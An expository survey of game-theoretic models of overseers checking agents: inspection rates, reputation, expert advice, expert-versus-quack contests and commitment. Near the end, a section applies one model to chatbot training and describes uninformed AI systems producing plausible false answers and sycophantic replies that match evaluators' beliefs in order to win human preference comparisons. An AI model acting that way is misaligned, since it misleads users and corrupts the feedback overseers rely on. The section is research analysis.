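With a fixed penalty, the checking rate stayed at g/p until more than three quarters of the office's analysts were honest, when checks stopped. When the penalty is a loss of reputation, the rate keeps falling as the agent's reputation rises. An agent with a reputation of 0.7 has more to lose than one with 0.25, so the overseer can keep him indifferent with about a third as many checks.

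A better reputation doesn't make an agent behave better. When L is between 0.175 and 0.75, each strategic agent cuts corners more often as strategic agents become fewer, just as with a fixed penalty. They cut corners least often, about 30 per cent of the time, at L = 0.175. At that point, their reputation is worth just enough to them that checking every time restrains them, and the overseer still has reason to check.

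The earlier result about penalties partly holds. If agents care twice as much about reputation (R = 40), the checking rate at L = 0.5 halves and the violation rate does not change. But at L = 0.15, where the overseer already checks everyone, doubling R cuts the violation rate from 0.5 to 0.25. Above L = 0.75, where she checks nobody, doubling R has no effect.

Suppose the same two people play repeatedly, each considering only the current page. Starting from 0.5, four clean checks raise the agent's reputation to 0.57, 0.65, 0.75 (just under the threshold) and then 0.85. About one strategic agent in six reaches 0.85. The overseer then never checks him again, so she learns nothing more about him, and he cuts corners on every later page. A strategic agent who looked ahead would want to reach that position, and R = 20 only crudely approximates its value to him. In models of repeated play, the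 value of a reputation comes from what it allows the agent to do later.

A reputation can be valuable even when no type of agent is conscientious. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) studies a patient seller who meets a stream of buyers, each of whom buys at most once and knows how the seller treated earlier buyers. Every type of seller gains by giving a trusting buyer shoddy goods, and the types differ only in how much good work costs them. In their best equilibria, all types except the one with the lowest cost do better than they could if buyers knew their costs, because they build up a reputation for low costs, exploit it and then rebuild it. No type in those equilibria randomises at every point, so even the seller whom the others imitate doesn't behave like an agent with a fixed violation rate. However, buyers see past results automatically, so the game doesn't include a decision about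 whether to check.

### Trust that runs down

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) models inspection as a decision. In one of its examples, a government gives aid on condition that the recipient controls corruption. The overseer (the donor) decides at every moment whether to keep paying and whether to inspect. The agent (the recipient) decides how much effort to make. His compliance is either good or bad and can change only when a shock arrives. After a shock, it is good with a probability equal to his effort when the shock arrived.

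The donor gains by paying a compliant recipient and loses by paying a noncompliant one, but she can only find out which he is by inspecting. She can't fine him, and although she can stop paying, she can't commit to stopping when she would rather continue. *Trust* here is the probability she assigns to his being compliant now, which is a current state of his work rather than a fixed type. Achim and Knoepfle look for equilibria in which both players' choices depend only on the current level of trust.

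Suppose the agent has just passed an inspection. Trust is 1, so the overseer would learn nothing from another inspection and pays without one. The agent expects no inspection for a while and makes no effort. The overseer knows this, so her trust gradually falls. If shocks arrive once a year on average, it is about 0.61 after six months.

Once trust falls to a certain level, she starts to inspect at random, at a constant rate, and he starts to make some effort. His effort increases as trust falls further, so trust falls more slowly and approaches a floor without reaching it. When she eventually inspects, trust jumps back to 1 if he passes, and the cycle starts again. If he fails, trust drops to 0 and the payments stop.

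As in the checking game, the agent's indifference condition sets the inspection rate. Let σ be that rate, λ the rate of shocks, ρ the rate at which he discounts the future, and Δ the difference between his prospects after passing an inspection and after failing one. Good compliance benefits him only if an inspection comes before the next shock, so having it now is worth σΔ/(σ + λ + ρ). Effort turns into compliance only when a shock arrives, so if a unit of effort costs him c, he is indifferent when

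λσΔ/(σ + λ + ρ) = c.

The more he has to lose by failing (a larger Δ), the less often she needs to inspect.

After a failure, the relationship can either recover or break down. In a *recovery* equilibrium, the agent makes full effort without pay. The overseer's trust in him rises, and when it reaches a set level, she inspects for certain. If he passes, the payments resume. If he fails, trust returns to 0 and he starts again. In a *breakdown* equilibrium, he makes no effort after the failure, she never inspects again, and the relationship ends. A breakdown equilibrium exists whenever a recovery equilibrium does.

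The difference lies in what the overseer hopes to find. While she is paying, an inspection helps her only if it turns up bad compliance, so the more effort she expects, the less reason she has to inspect. As in the checking game, this circle ends in randomising. Once she has stopped paying, an inspection helps her only if it turns up good compliance. Effort then gives her a reason to inspect, and the prospect of an inspection gives him a reason to make an effort, so each will do their part if and only if they expect the other to.

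Messages from the agent can help with this second problem. Suppose he observes his own compliance and can send the overseer a message at no cost. If inspections cost little enough and payments are valuable enough, there is an equilibrium in which he makes full effort after a failure and reports as soon as his compliance is good. She inspects as soon as he reports. He sometimes also reports an improvement that hasn't happened. If every report were true, she would have no reason to inspect, and he could then report whatever he liked. Reporting shortens the wait for payments to resume and avoids some pointless inspections. The overseer does at least as well as in an ordinary recovery, and an ordinary recovery is at least as good for her as a breakdown. Messages don't help while she is still paying, because he would always send the one that delays the next inspection.

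In the checking game, halving the loss from a check halved the violation rate. Achim and Knoepfle find that cheaper inspections can instead eliminate the agent's effort. The overseer inspects more often, which shortens the period in which the agent is paid for doing nothing. That period is part of the reward for passing an inspection, and if it is too short, he may stop trying.

They cite real examples of such patterns, including the US workplace safety regulator, which leaves at least two years between inspections, and aid to Pakistan and Kenya, where rising corruption led donors to freeze funds until the governments made reforms. The aid cases fit the model quite well. The regulator's minimum gap is weaker support because setting it in advance is a form of commitment, and in the model the gap appears without commitment.

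### When the overseer's ability is in doubt

*Monitoring with Career Concerns* (Marinovic and Szydlowski, 2020) turns from the agent's reputation to the overseer's. Unlike in the models so far, neither she nor the agent knows how good her checks are. A capable overseer sometimes detects manipulation, and an incapable one never does. A detection brings her a reward, penalizes the agent, and ends the relationship. Her ability can decay permanently unless she works to maintain it.

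Each time the agent manipulates and gets away with it, both he and the overseer think less of her ability. He therefore has two reasons to manipulate, the immediate gain and what he learns about her. Suppose he gains 2 a month, the penalty is 10, and a capable overseer detects steady manipulation at a rate of 0.5 a month. An agent who cared only about the present would manipulate whenever her reputation, the probability that she is capable, was below 2/(0.5 × 10) = 0.4. If she always keeps up her skills, an agent who looks ahead starts manipulating at a higher reputation than that, because going unpunished gives him reason to think later manipulation is safer.

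If the reward for detection is large enough, the overseer's reputation passes through three stages in equilibrium. While it is high, the agent doesn't manipulate, so she has nothing to detect and stops maintaining her skills. Once it has fallen far enough, he starts to manipulate and she starts to work on her skills again. If she still detects nothing, she eventually concludes that she probably can't detect manipulation, and stops trying. She could have deterred him forever by maintaining her skills from the start, but then she would never have earned a reward, because there would have been no manipulation to detect.

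Neither player randomises in this equilibrium, and both switch from one fixed choice to another when her reputation crosses a threshold. Marinovic and Szydlowski also assume that each side can see what the other is doing, and that she lacks only the evidence to punish him. These assumptions fit a company board that approves accounts it doesn't fully understand, but not a manager who can't tell careful work from careless work.

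More effort from the overseer can also increase manipulation. An agent who expects the overseer's skills to decay has a reason to wait until manipulation is safer. He gains less by waiting if she is maintaining her skills, so he may as well start now. The model therefore has a range of equilibria, and the ones with the most effort from the overseer also have the most manipulation.

Term limits help, because an agent gains less from learning that his overseer is ineffective if someone else will soon replace her. They may also limit corruption. In a version of the model with bribes, if the reward for detection is neither very large nor very small, an overseer refuses bribes while her reputation is high and accepts them after a long run without detections. This is a reason to rotate auditors even if they don't grow friendly with their clients.

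### Bad work done to look good

In all of these models, an agent who wants to protect his reputation works better. *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting* (Deb, Mitchell and Pai, 2022) describes a case where the same wish makes him work worse. In each period, an overseer decides whether to keep an agent, who wants to stay as long as possible. A good agent sometimes has a sound idea, which always succeeds, and sometimes a risky one, which usually fails and isn't worth trying. A bad agent has only bad ideas, which never succeed, so one success proves that an agent is good.

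An agent who hasn't yet proved himself will therefore try his risky ideas too, because a success would secure his position and the overseer bears the loss from a failure. Suppose a good agent has a sound idea in one period out of five and a risky idea in two out of five, and that one risky idea in ten succeeds. The overseer gains 1 from a success, loses 2 from a failure, and loses 0.02 each period she keeps the agent on. She discounts payoffs by a factor of 0.9 per period. If she knew he was good, he could stick to sound ideas and be worth 0.18 a period to her, or a discounted total of 1.8.

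Suppose she has to find out whether he is good by giving him one period to prove himself. Even if he is good, his chance of a success is only 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24. A success is worth 1 now and 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62 later, so the chance of one adds about 0.63 to her expected payoff. His chance of a failure is 0.36, which subtracts 0.72. After also subtracting her 0.02, she expects to lose about 0.11, and more if he might be bad.

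Deb and colleagues prove that when this one-period trial isn't worthwhile for the overseer, she never takes the agent on, even for a longer trial. With these numbers, she refuses even if she is 99 per cent sure that he is good. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki had found a similar collapse in 2003 for an agent who meets a series of short-lived overseers. Deb and colleagues extend the result to an overseer who stays and cares about the future. Bonuses don't help, because a reward for success adds to the temptation to gamble, but charging the agent for his failures would.

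Their proof assumes that the overseer won't permanently drop an agent as soon as he has proved himself. Without that assumption, the relationship can work. In the simplest version, she keeps him for a fixed number of periods and then lets him go whatever has happened. His reputation can't affect how long he stays, so he may as well pursue only his sound ideas. Deb and colleagues offer this as a defence of term limits for politicians. Term limits work here because they remove even good people from office, which is the usual objection to them.

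Once an agent has proved himself, both sides would gain by cancelling the agreement. If he expects that to happen, he has a reason to gamble again. A legal term limit avoids this problem because the voters can't waive it for a politician they have come to trust.

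## When the agent is an expert who wants to seem well informed

Suppose the manager asks the analyst whether a client's sales will rise next year, instead of giving him a page to prepare. He can't cut corners, because his only task is to say what he thinks, and he doesn't care what she does with the answer. But he wants her to think he is well informed, and this is enough to distort what he tells her.

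Game theorists call this setting *reputational cheap talk*. In cheap talk, the choice of message affects the sender only through how the listener interprets it. The agent is now an expert, and his reputation is the probability the overseer assigns to his being well informed. The overseer checks his advice by comparing it with what happened.

### Shading advice towards what the overseer expects

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, show that an expert who wants to look accurate usually won't report accurately. Their expert receives a private signal about some fact, such as next year's growth rate. More able experts receive more accurate signals, but he doesn't know his own ability. He makes a report, the overseer later learns the true growth rate, and she uses both to revise her opinion of him.

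Suppose everyone expects growth of 2 per cent and the expert's signal is 5 per cent. He knows that signals are noisy. If he gives his signal and the general expectation equal weight, his best estimate is 3.5 per cent. Suppose also that the overseer takes every report to be the signal the expert received. If he reports 5 per cent, growth will probably turn out lower, and she will conclude that his signal was poor. He makes a better impression by reporting 3.5 per cent. When beliefs about growth follow a bell curve both before and after the signal, his best lie is to claim that his signal was exactly equal to his best estimate.

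An overseer who understands this can't simply undo the shading. If she reads a report of 3.5 as a signal of 5, the expert can report 2.75 to make her think his signal was 3.5.

Ottaviani and Sørensen's main theorem is that when signals vary continuously, truthful reporting is generically not an equilibrium. Exceptions exist, but a tiny change in people's prior beliefs, or in how the expert values his reputation, is enough to destroy them. If the signal and the outcome together reveal anything about ability, some claims will make a better impression than others. For honesty to be an equilibrium, the expert's temptations to claim a little more and a little less would have to cancel out at every possible signal.

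One exception arises when nobody has a prior expectation for the expert to shade the report towards. Another arises when the signal is either exactly right or pure noise, because then only a report that matches the signal has any chance of being exactly right.

The expert can also be honest when there are only two signals and two possible outcomes, because he can't shade his report slightly. If signals are right three quarters of the time, he will report his signal truthfully as long as the generally expected chance of a rise is between a quarter and three quarters. Outside that range, the outcome people already expect is more likely even when his signal points the other way, so he would always predict that outcome and the overseer would learn nothing from his advice.

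In a companion paper, *Professional advice*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) work out how much information the expert can convey in one version of the model with continuous signals. His messages can have at most two distinct meanings, so he can convey the direction of his information, such as "higher than you think", but not its strength. If the overseer's expectation is already very concentrated, the expert can't convey even the direction.

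The expert doesn't gain from this on average. If his payoff is proportional to his reputation, he expects the same payoff in every equilibrium, because beliefs updated by Bayes' rule equal the prior on average. The overseer is worse off because she decides with less information than he had.

An expert's existing reputation may affect how much he holds back. In *Risky Advice and Reputational Bias*, Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025) study an expert who recommends either a risky action, which can visibly fail, or a safe one, which reveals little. Under a condition on how revealing failures are, experts with higher reputations recommend the risky action less often but are right more often when they do. However, the condition comes close to assuming the result, because it requires that, for an expert on the borderline, the reputational advantage of risky advice doesn't grow as his reputation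 rises.

### An expert who has to guess

Now suppose the expert knows whether he is informed. A question has two possible answers, A and B, and A is right with probability q = 0.6. The expert is informed with probability L = 0.5, in which case he knows the right answer and reports it. Otherwise he knows only that A is more likely to be right. The overseer later learns the right answer.

A wrong answer reduces his reputation to 0, because an informed expert never gives one. A right answer helps his reputation more when uninformed experts give that answer less often. If uninformed experts say A with probability a, an expert who correctly says A has a reputation of L/(L + (1 − L)a), and one who correctly says B has a reputation of L/(L + (1 − L)(1 − a)).

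Uninformed experts can't all give the same answer in equilibrium. If they all said A, a correct A would leave an expert's reputation at 0.5, while a correct B would prove that he was informed. An uninformed expert would then expect a reputation of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from saying A and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 from saying B, so he would rather say B. If they all said B, he would expect 0.6 from saying A and only 0.2 from saying B, so he would rather say A.

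He is indifferent when

qL/(L + (1 − L)a) = (1 − q)L/(L + (1 − L)(1 − a)),

which gives

a* = (q − (1 − q)L)/(1 − L) = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

At this rate, a correct answer of A gives the expert a reputation of 0.56, and a correct answer of B gives him 0.83. Either answer gives the uninformed expert an expected reputation of one third. The informed expert prefers to tell the truth, since a wrong answer would reduce his reputation to zero.

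The overseer receives wrong advice 22 per cent of the time. If uninformed experts always said A, the figure would be 20 per cent. The difference arises because some uninformed experts name the less likely answer, which will make them seem to have inside knowledge if it turns out right.

The advice is even worse if nobody ever learns the right answer. The uninformed expert then says A with probability q, as often as an informed expert does. The overseer learns nothing about the expert from either answer, so his reputation stays at 0.5. The informed expert also has less reason to be honest, because a false answer would no longer harm him.

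| How often the overseer learns the right answer | How often an uninformed expert says A | How often the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 24% |
| Half the time | 66% | 23.4% |
| Always | 80% | 22% |

More checking therefore improves the advice a little, by making it riskier to name the unlikely answer.

A pure equilibrium returns when qL is at least 1 − q, because saying A is then worth at least as much as saying B even if every uninformed expert says A. With L = 0.5, this happens when A is right at least two thirds of the time.

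That result depends on informed experts never being wrong. In the closest case that Ottaviani and Sørensen consider, even the most able expert can make a mistake. If only able experts gave the unexpected answer, giving it would show that an expert was able even when the answer turned out wrong, so less able experts would give it too. Some less able experts therefore randomise no matter how strongly the evidence favours A.

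### Why experts rarely say "I don't know"

The overseer in the guessing example would like uninformed experts to admit that they don't know, because she could then choose A herself and be wrong only 20 per cent of the time. But only an uninformed expert would admit this, so doing so would reduce his reputation to 0, while guessing gives him an expected reputation of one third.

Backus and Little (2020), in *I Don't Know*, add that some questions have no answer anyone could know in advance, so admitting ignorance doesn't prove that an expert is incompetent. They find that even good experts are reluctant to admit ignorance, and that checking whether predictions came true doesn't fully solve the problem.

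A variation on the guessing example shows why. Suppose that three questions in five are unanswerable, meaning that the most anyone can say is that A has a 0.6 chance. A competent expert recognises these questions and knows the answers to the rest. An incompetent expert can't tell the two kinds of question apart. Half of all experts are competent.

Suppose everyone who doesn't know the answer says so. Out of 100 experts, 50 incompetent ones and 30 competent ones admit ignorance, so an admission leaves an expert with a reputation of 30/80, or 0.375. Only competent experts give answers, so a correct answer brings a reputation of 1. Guessing A therefore gives an expected reputation of 0.6, more than the 0.375 from admitting ignorance. A competent expert facing an unanswerable question has the same incentive to guess as an incompetent one, because his guess is just as likely to be right.

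Backus and Little's remedy is for the overseer to check afterwards whether the question was answerable, as well as whether the answer was right. An expert who answers an unanswerable question then reveals that he is incompetent, since a competent expert would have declined. For an incompetent expert, admitting ignorance is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, because three times in five the question is unanswerable and competent experts admit ignorance too. Guessing A is worth only 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, because it helps him only if the question was answerable and A was right. He therefore does better to admit that he doesn't know.

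The remedy works only if somebody can tell, at least in hindsight, what was knowable. It is also less effective when most questions have answers. If only half were unanswerable, a guess would be worth 0.3 and an admission 0.25, so some incompetent experts would go back to guessing.

Experts may also claim to know less than they do. In *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), the expert's reputation depends on whether the action taken on his advice turns out to be correct. If the penalty for looking incompetent is large enough, competent experts pretend to be ignorant and recommend a simple rule. The paper attributes the difference from Backus and Little's result to how it defines competence.

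### When watching the expert makes matters worse

In the guessing example, the overseer always heard the advice and gained by learning the right answer. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) separates these two kinds of information and finds that seeing the consequences of an agent's decision helps the overseer, but seeing the decision itself can harm her.

His numerical example works well as a story about an engineer deciding whether to strip down an engine. Half of all engines have a hidden crack. A good engineer always suspects a crack when there is one, but also suspects one in half of sound engines. A bad engineer suspects a crack half the time, whether or not there is one. Half of engineers are good, and no engineer knows which kind he is.

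Suppose the overseer learns only whether the engineer's decision was right. If the engineer follows his suspicions, a right decision gives him a reputation of 3/5 and a wrong one gives him 1/3. He therefore wants to be right, so he follows his suspicions and is right five times in eight.

Now suppose the overseer also sees what the engineer decided. If she expects him to follow his suspicions, stripping a cracked engine gives him a reputation of 2/3, and leaving it alone gives him 0, because a good engineer would have noticed the crack. On a sound engine, either decision leaves him at 1/2. Stripping is never worse for his reputation and is sometimes better, so he strips every engine, whatever he suspects. He is right only half the time, and the overseer learns nothing about his ability.

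Prat proves that this happens when one signal is much better news about ability than the other. If a good engineer also judged sound engines correctly at least three quarters of the time, he would follow his suspicions even with the overseer watching. She would then gain by watching, because she would learn more about his ability without making his decisions worse.

Once the engineer has acted on his suspicions, the overseer always gains by looking at what he did. His decision will therefore stay hidden from her only if she commits in advance not to look.

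Fear of a visible failure stops an expert from conforming. So the more likely the overseer is to learn the consequences of his decisions, the more often she can see the decisions themselves without making him conform. Prat thinks this could explain why open-government laws in more than thirty countries allow some secrecy while officials are still making a decision. He also cites a finding that pension funds performed worse than mutual funds, even though professional investors watch them more closely. That fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

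### Choosing between an expert and a quack

So far, the expert's payoff has been the overseer's opinion of him, but often an expert cares about her opinion only because she will use it to choose somebody. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that competition between experts with independent signals makes no difference in their model, but they noted that the model can't describe a contest in which the expert with the best reputation takes the whole reward.

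Hörner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, study a contest of this kind. The overseer, whom they call the judge, faces an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. The two speakers know which is which, but the judge doesn't. Each answers without hearing the other's answer, and then the judge must choose one of them. She wants to choose the expert, and each speaker wants to be chosen.

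The truth is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. The overseer never learns it, but she has a rough estimate that is sure to be within some distance of it, say 0.5. Any answer further than 0.5 from her estimate must be false, but her estimate gives her no reason to favour one of the remaining possible answers over another.

In the equilibrium that is best for the overseer, the expert tells the truth and the quack picks a number at random, with every value equally likely. Taken on their own, the quack's answers look just like true ones. The expert's answer is always consistent with the overseer's estimate, so she can tell which of the two is the expert only when the quack's answer is inconsistent with it.

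The quack has to copy the distribution of true answers for the same reason that the analyst has to cut corners at exactly the right rate. The overseer is indifferent between two surviving answers only if he does. Suppose he favoured numbers near the middle. When both answers survived, the overseer would suspect the one nearer the middle and choose the other speaker, so the quack would do better by moving outwards. If he favoured the extremes, he would do better by moving inwards, by the same argument.

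The quack must also be willing to randomise, which depends on what the overseer does when she is indifferent. His answer survives half the time if he says 0 but only a quarter of the time if he says 1, because fewer possible truths lie close to 1. If she tossed a coin between surviving answers, he would win 25 per cent of the time by saying 0 and 12.5 per cent by saying 1, so he would always choose an answer near the middle.

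The overseer can remove this temptation by favouring the more extreme of two surviving answers. In equilibrium, she picks the quack 42 per cent of the time when the quack's answer of 0 survives, and 83 per cent of the time when an answer of 1 survives. This higher chance of being picked makes up for the extreme answer's lower chance of surviving, so the quack is picked about 21 per cent of the time whatever the answer. The overseer therefore picks the expert 79 per cent of the time.

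Hörner and Onuchic prove that rewarding extreme answers doesn't tempt the expert to exaggerate. He would gain no more by replacing the truth with another answer than the quack would gain by making the same switch. Under the overseer's rule, the quack can't gain from any switch, so the expert can't either.

### Why commitment doesn't help here

Once the expert is telling the truth, the overseer picks correctly exactly when she doesn't pick the quack, so her game against the quack is zero-sum. In such a game, neither side gains by fixing a mixed strategy in advance and announcing it. Hörner and Onuchic prove the stronger result that even an overseer who could commit to any procedure for questioning the two speakers couldn't identify the expert more often. A longer debate wouldn't help, and when her own estimate is fairly precise, letting the second speaker hear the first makes her worse off.

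This depends on the rules that she must choose somebody and that no money changes hands. If she could commit to a procedure that sometimes chose nobody, she could identify the expert every time, because both speakers know who he is.

Here, the expert's payoff depends on the overseer's choice, which is the crucial difference from Ottaviani and Sørensen. A payoff based on her belief has to be the same for two equally credible speakers, but an overseer choosing between them can favour either one without going against her own interests. Hörner and Onuchic show that if she tosses a coin in these cases, experts are again drawn towards the expected answer. The presence of a rival seems to matter less, since they also find equilibria in which an expert tells the truth in a version with one speaker and a fixed alternative.

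The expert still tells the truth under several variations of the model, but the quack's behaviour is more sensitive. Suppose the overseer initially thinks the first speaker is twice as likely as the second to be the expert. If the first speaker is the quack, he gives only answers between −0.5 and 0.5, but if the second speaker is the quack, he still uses the whole range. Quacks may also avoid extreme answers when extreme truths are rare.

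The proof still works if the expert's knowledge is incomplete and the quack knows something, as long as the quack's information is the expert's with noise added. It doesn't work if the two have separate sources of information, which excludes many ordinary disagreements between professionals, where each has seen something the other hasn't.

### People comparing chatbot answers

Hörner and Onuchic's main application is the training of AI chatbots. In one common method, people compare two answers to the same question, and developers use their choices to reward the kind of answer people prefer. The expert is a system with access to the source or tool the question requires. The quack lacks that access but can still produce a plausible answer. Neither has the goal of misleading anyone, but each receives a reward when the evaluator picks its answer.

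In the model, the informed system answers truthfully, so every *hallucination* (a false answer presented as fact) comes from the uninformed one. In the basic version, these false answers have the same distribution as true ones. They become safer and more *sycophantic* (closer to what the evaluator already believes) when correct answers are rarely surprising or when the uninformed system has the better reputation. Researchers could test this prediction by telling people different things about a system's reputation and seeing how the errors change.

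How often an evaluator can be certain of the right answer also depends on the accuracy of her own estimate. She can be certain 58 per cent of the time if her estimate is within 0.5 of the truth, but only 33 per cent of the time if it is within 1. The quack behaves the same way in both cases, so two people using the same pair of systems can end up knowing very different amounts.

The weak point is that the evaluator must favour the more surprising of two equally plausible answers by just the right amount. She is indifferent between them, so nothing in her own payoff makes her do so. The manager had the same problem with her checking rate of 0.2. Real evaluators may well favour the less surprising answer. Hörner and Onuchic cite 2024 work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human preference data rewards answers that match what users already believe. With evaluators like that, an uninformed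 system would learn to say what people expect.

The model also assumes that exactly one of the two systems is informed. But developers often ask people to compare two answers from the same system, so both may come from an expert or both from a quack.

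## What the overseer loses by being unable to commit

The overseer in the checking game gains a lot from commitment, unlike the judge who chooses between an expert and a quack. Suppose the manager can commit to reworking pages at random at a rate just above 0.2, and the analyst knows it. Cutting corners then has an expected payoff just below 0, so he works carefully on every page. She loses about 0.2 a page, all of it from checking, compared with 1 a page in the mixed equilibrium.

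She checks almost exactly as often in both cases. Out of every 100 pages, she reworks about 20 either way. In the mixed equilibrium, another 20 bad pages reach the client and do harm of 80, whereas with commitment none do. What changes is how the analyst acts when he is indifferent. In the mixed equilibrium, he cuts corners a quarter of the time because only that rate keeps the manager willing to randomise. Once she has bound herself, her willingness no longer matters, and a checking rate slightly above 0.2 settles his choice. (Strictly, no rate above 0.2 is the best one, since she could always go a little lower.)

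The overseer therefore loses k(1 − g/p), or 0.8 a page, by being unable to commit. The analyst's expected payoff is 0 in both cases, so he would lose nothing if she could commit. If she could, she would also have a reason to want harsher penalties, because doubling p to 20 would let her halve the announced rate and lose only 0.1 a page. Without commitment, the same change does nothing for her.

To gain from commitment, the overseer has to commit to checking pages at random. If she committed to checking every page, she would lose 1 per page, the same as in the mixed equilibrium, and if she committed to never checking, she would lose 4 per page.

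This is the inspector leadership that Maschler introduced in 1966. As Ferguson and Melolidakis describe his solution, both sides play as they would in a zero-sum game based on the violator's payoffs, so the inspector picks a strategy that leaves the violator with as little as possible. In the checking game, any rate of at least 0.2 holds the agent's expected payoff to 0, and the overseer does best with the lowest such rate because it requires the least checking. In Dresher's two-day customs problem, the inspector scores a half if the smuggler never tries to cross, and he does best by using his one inspection on the first day with probability 1/3. The smuggler then expects to lose 1/3 whether he crosses at once or waits.

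### Holding the overseer to her promise

The manager will be tempted to skip checks once the analyst is careful. She gains only 1 by skipping a check, so a fine of slightly more than 1 for each skipped check would be enough to keep her checking.

It is hard to notice when the manager has skipped a check. If she rolls a die in private to decide whether to check, she can always claim that the result was not to. Her record won't quickly show whether she is skipping checks either, since a manager who honestly checks one page in five will check none of the next ten about 11 per cent of the time. Somebody else has to see the roll, or she has to commit to a total number of checks over a long period.

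The analyst must also know about the commitment, and even a small chance of error causes problems. Suppose the manager either installs software that sends one page in four for rework, or installs nothing and never checks. The analyst tries to observe which she has done, but he gets it wrong one time in a hundred.

If the overseer were certain to install the software, the agent would dismiss any sign that she hadn't as one of his rare mistakes, and he would work carefully whatever he saw. She could then leave the software out and save 0.25 a page, so she can't be certain to install it in any equilibrium, however rare his mistakes. Kyle Bagwell drew attention to this problem with noisy observation in 1995.

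Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in 1997 with an argument that uses mixed equilibria. In the software example, the mixed equilibrium preserves nearly all the value of commitment. The manager installs the software 99.7 per cent of the time. The analyst is careful when he sees it. When he doesn't see it, he cuts corners 6 per cent of the time, just often enough to keep her willing to install it. She loses 0.252 a page, compared with 0.25 if he never made a mistake.

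The overseer's loss rises gradually as the agent's observation becomes less accurate. It is 0.27 if he is wrong one time in ten and 0.37 if he is wrong three times in ten. If he is wrong half the time, his observation carries no information, and she loses 1, as in the ordinary checking game. An overseer therefore doesn't need perfect publicity, provided the players reach this equilibrium.

### Committing to something else

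Fahad Khalil named the overseer's problem in the title of his 1997 article, *Auditing without Commitment*. She can't commit to a checking rate, but she may still be able to sign a contract that gives her a reason to check later. The contract could make the agent pay his penalty to her. If the payment is worth 10 to her, catching bad work now improves her payoff by 14 before she subtracts the cost of the check. She is indifferent between checking and not checking when 14x = 1, where x is the violation rate. The violation rate therefore falls from 1/4 to 1/14, and she loses about 0.29 a page, which gives her most of what commitment would have achieved.

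The manager could also delegate the checks. *Delegation as Commitment*, a 1989 paper by Nahum Melumad and Dilip Mookherjee, is about tax audits, but delegation can also serve as commitment in the checking game. Suppose the manager hires an inspector who bears the cost of each check and earns only a bonus of 20 for each bad page he catches. He is willing to randomise when the expected bonus from a check equals its cost, or 20x = 1, so the violation rate x is 1/20. The analyst's indifference condition still sets the checking rate at 0.2. The manager pays an average of 0.2 a page in bonuses and loses 0.16 on bad pages that the inspector misses, so her total loss is 0.36. With a bonus of 100, it falls to 0.23, and it approaches 0.2 as the bonus grows.

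This only works if the manager and the inspector can't secretly change their agreement. With a bonus of 20, a check costs the inspector 1 and averts harm of only 0.2 on average, so together they would gain 0.8 by agreeing to skip it. The manager has replaced a commitment to check with a commitment to a contract, which helps her only if the contract is harder to undo. A large bonus also tempts the inspector to report faults that aren't there.

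### Commitment or professional judgement

An overseer who fixes her checks in advance can't respond to what she learns later. In *Audit the Auditors*, Gao, Lu and Yang (2026) weigh this drawback against the benefits of commitment. Their example is the oversight of American audit firms, which used to rely heavily on firms reviewing one another. In 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a public inspectorate, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board.

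In their model, the agent is an auditor who examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. More effort makes him more likely to recognise a bad one. If he approves the project, the overseer can verify his opinion. Each increase in her chance of finding the truth costs more than the last. The auditor suffers a loss if she finds that he approved a bad project. Under *judgement*, which represents peer review, she receives a private signal about the project and then decides how thoroughly to verify. Under *commitment*, which represents public inspection, she receives no signal but fixes the level of verification before the auditor starts work.

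Gao and colleagues prove that judgement is better for her if and only if the signal is informative enough. Their equations also show how informative it has to be in a particular case. Two ratios measure how strongly the auditor and the overseer respond to incentives, and both must be below 1. With both at 0.9, bad investments and verification together cost the overseer the following amounts for every 100 that a project requires:

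| What the overseer has | Chance that she detects a bad project the auditor approved | Chance that the auditor recognises a bad project | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither commitment nor a signal | 0.40 | 0.18 | 32.6 |
| Commitment | 0.53 | 0.24 | 31.6 |
| A perfect signal | 0.90 | 0.41 | 16.4 |

If the signal either reveals the truth or is silent, it needs to reveal the truth in only about 6 per cent of cases to be as good as commitment. Commitment is worth much less here than in the checking game because the auditor responds gradually. The manager can change the analyst's behaviour completely by moving her checking rate just past 0.2, but this overseer needs much more verification to get a little more effort.

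Commitment becomes more attractive when verification is more expensive, because an overseer who cannot commit becomes reluctant to follow up her suspicions. It also becomes more attractive when the auditor has more to lose. An overseer who cannot commit then trusts him more and verifies less, while one who can commit verifies more because her threat is more effective. Researchers could look for these opposite responses in data on overseers with and without commitment.

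The existing evidence is less direct. Gao and colleagues cite a 2021 finding that public inspections improved audits mainly at the four largest firms, and they suggest that complex audits are costly to verify. The finding fits the model, but large audit firms differ from small ones in many other ways, and both real systems combine some judgement with some commitment.

### Too much accuracy

In the checking game, more accurate checks always help the overseer, because her expected loss is k/d, where d is the probability that a check detects bad work. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) describes a setting where greater accuracy can hurt her. The agent is an applicant who can put effort into preparing for a test. Preparing is easier for abler applicants, but it does not itself benefit the overseer. She sees a score equal to the applicant's effort plus noise, and approves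 him if the score is high enough.

In one example, ability is spread evenly between 5 and 15, and approving an applicant is worth the applicant's ability minus 11 to the overseer, so only 40 per cent of applicants are worth approving. When the test is almost free of noise, everyone with an ability above about 7.8 prepares and passes, so nearly 45 per cent of those she approves are unqualified. She earns 0.28 per applicant, but would earn 0.8 if she approved only the qualified ones.

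Accuracy causes this by making preparation more likely to succeed. A mediocre applicant might not prepare for a test that he could easily fail by bad luck, but an accurate test makes the effort worthwhile. The overseer would like to deter him with a high standard. But if only qualified applicants prepared, those who fell just short would mostly be qualified people who had been unlucky, and once she saw their scores she would want to approve them. Applicants foresee this leniency, so the less able ones prepare too.

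Si and Zhou prove that the overseer's payoff rises and then falls as the test becomes more accurate. If she chooses the accuracy in private, she always picks the maximum, because a more accurate score helps her sort the applicants whatever they have done. The applicants expect this, and she ends up worse off than if she could have committed to a noisier test.

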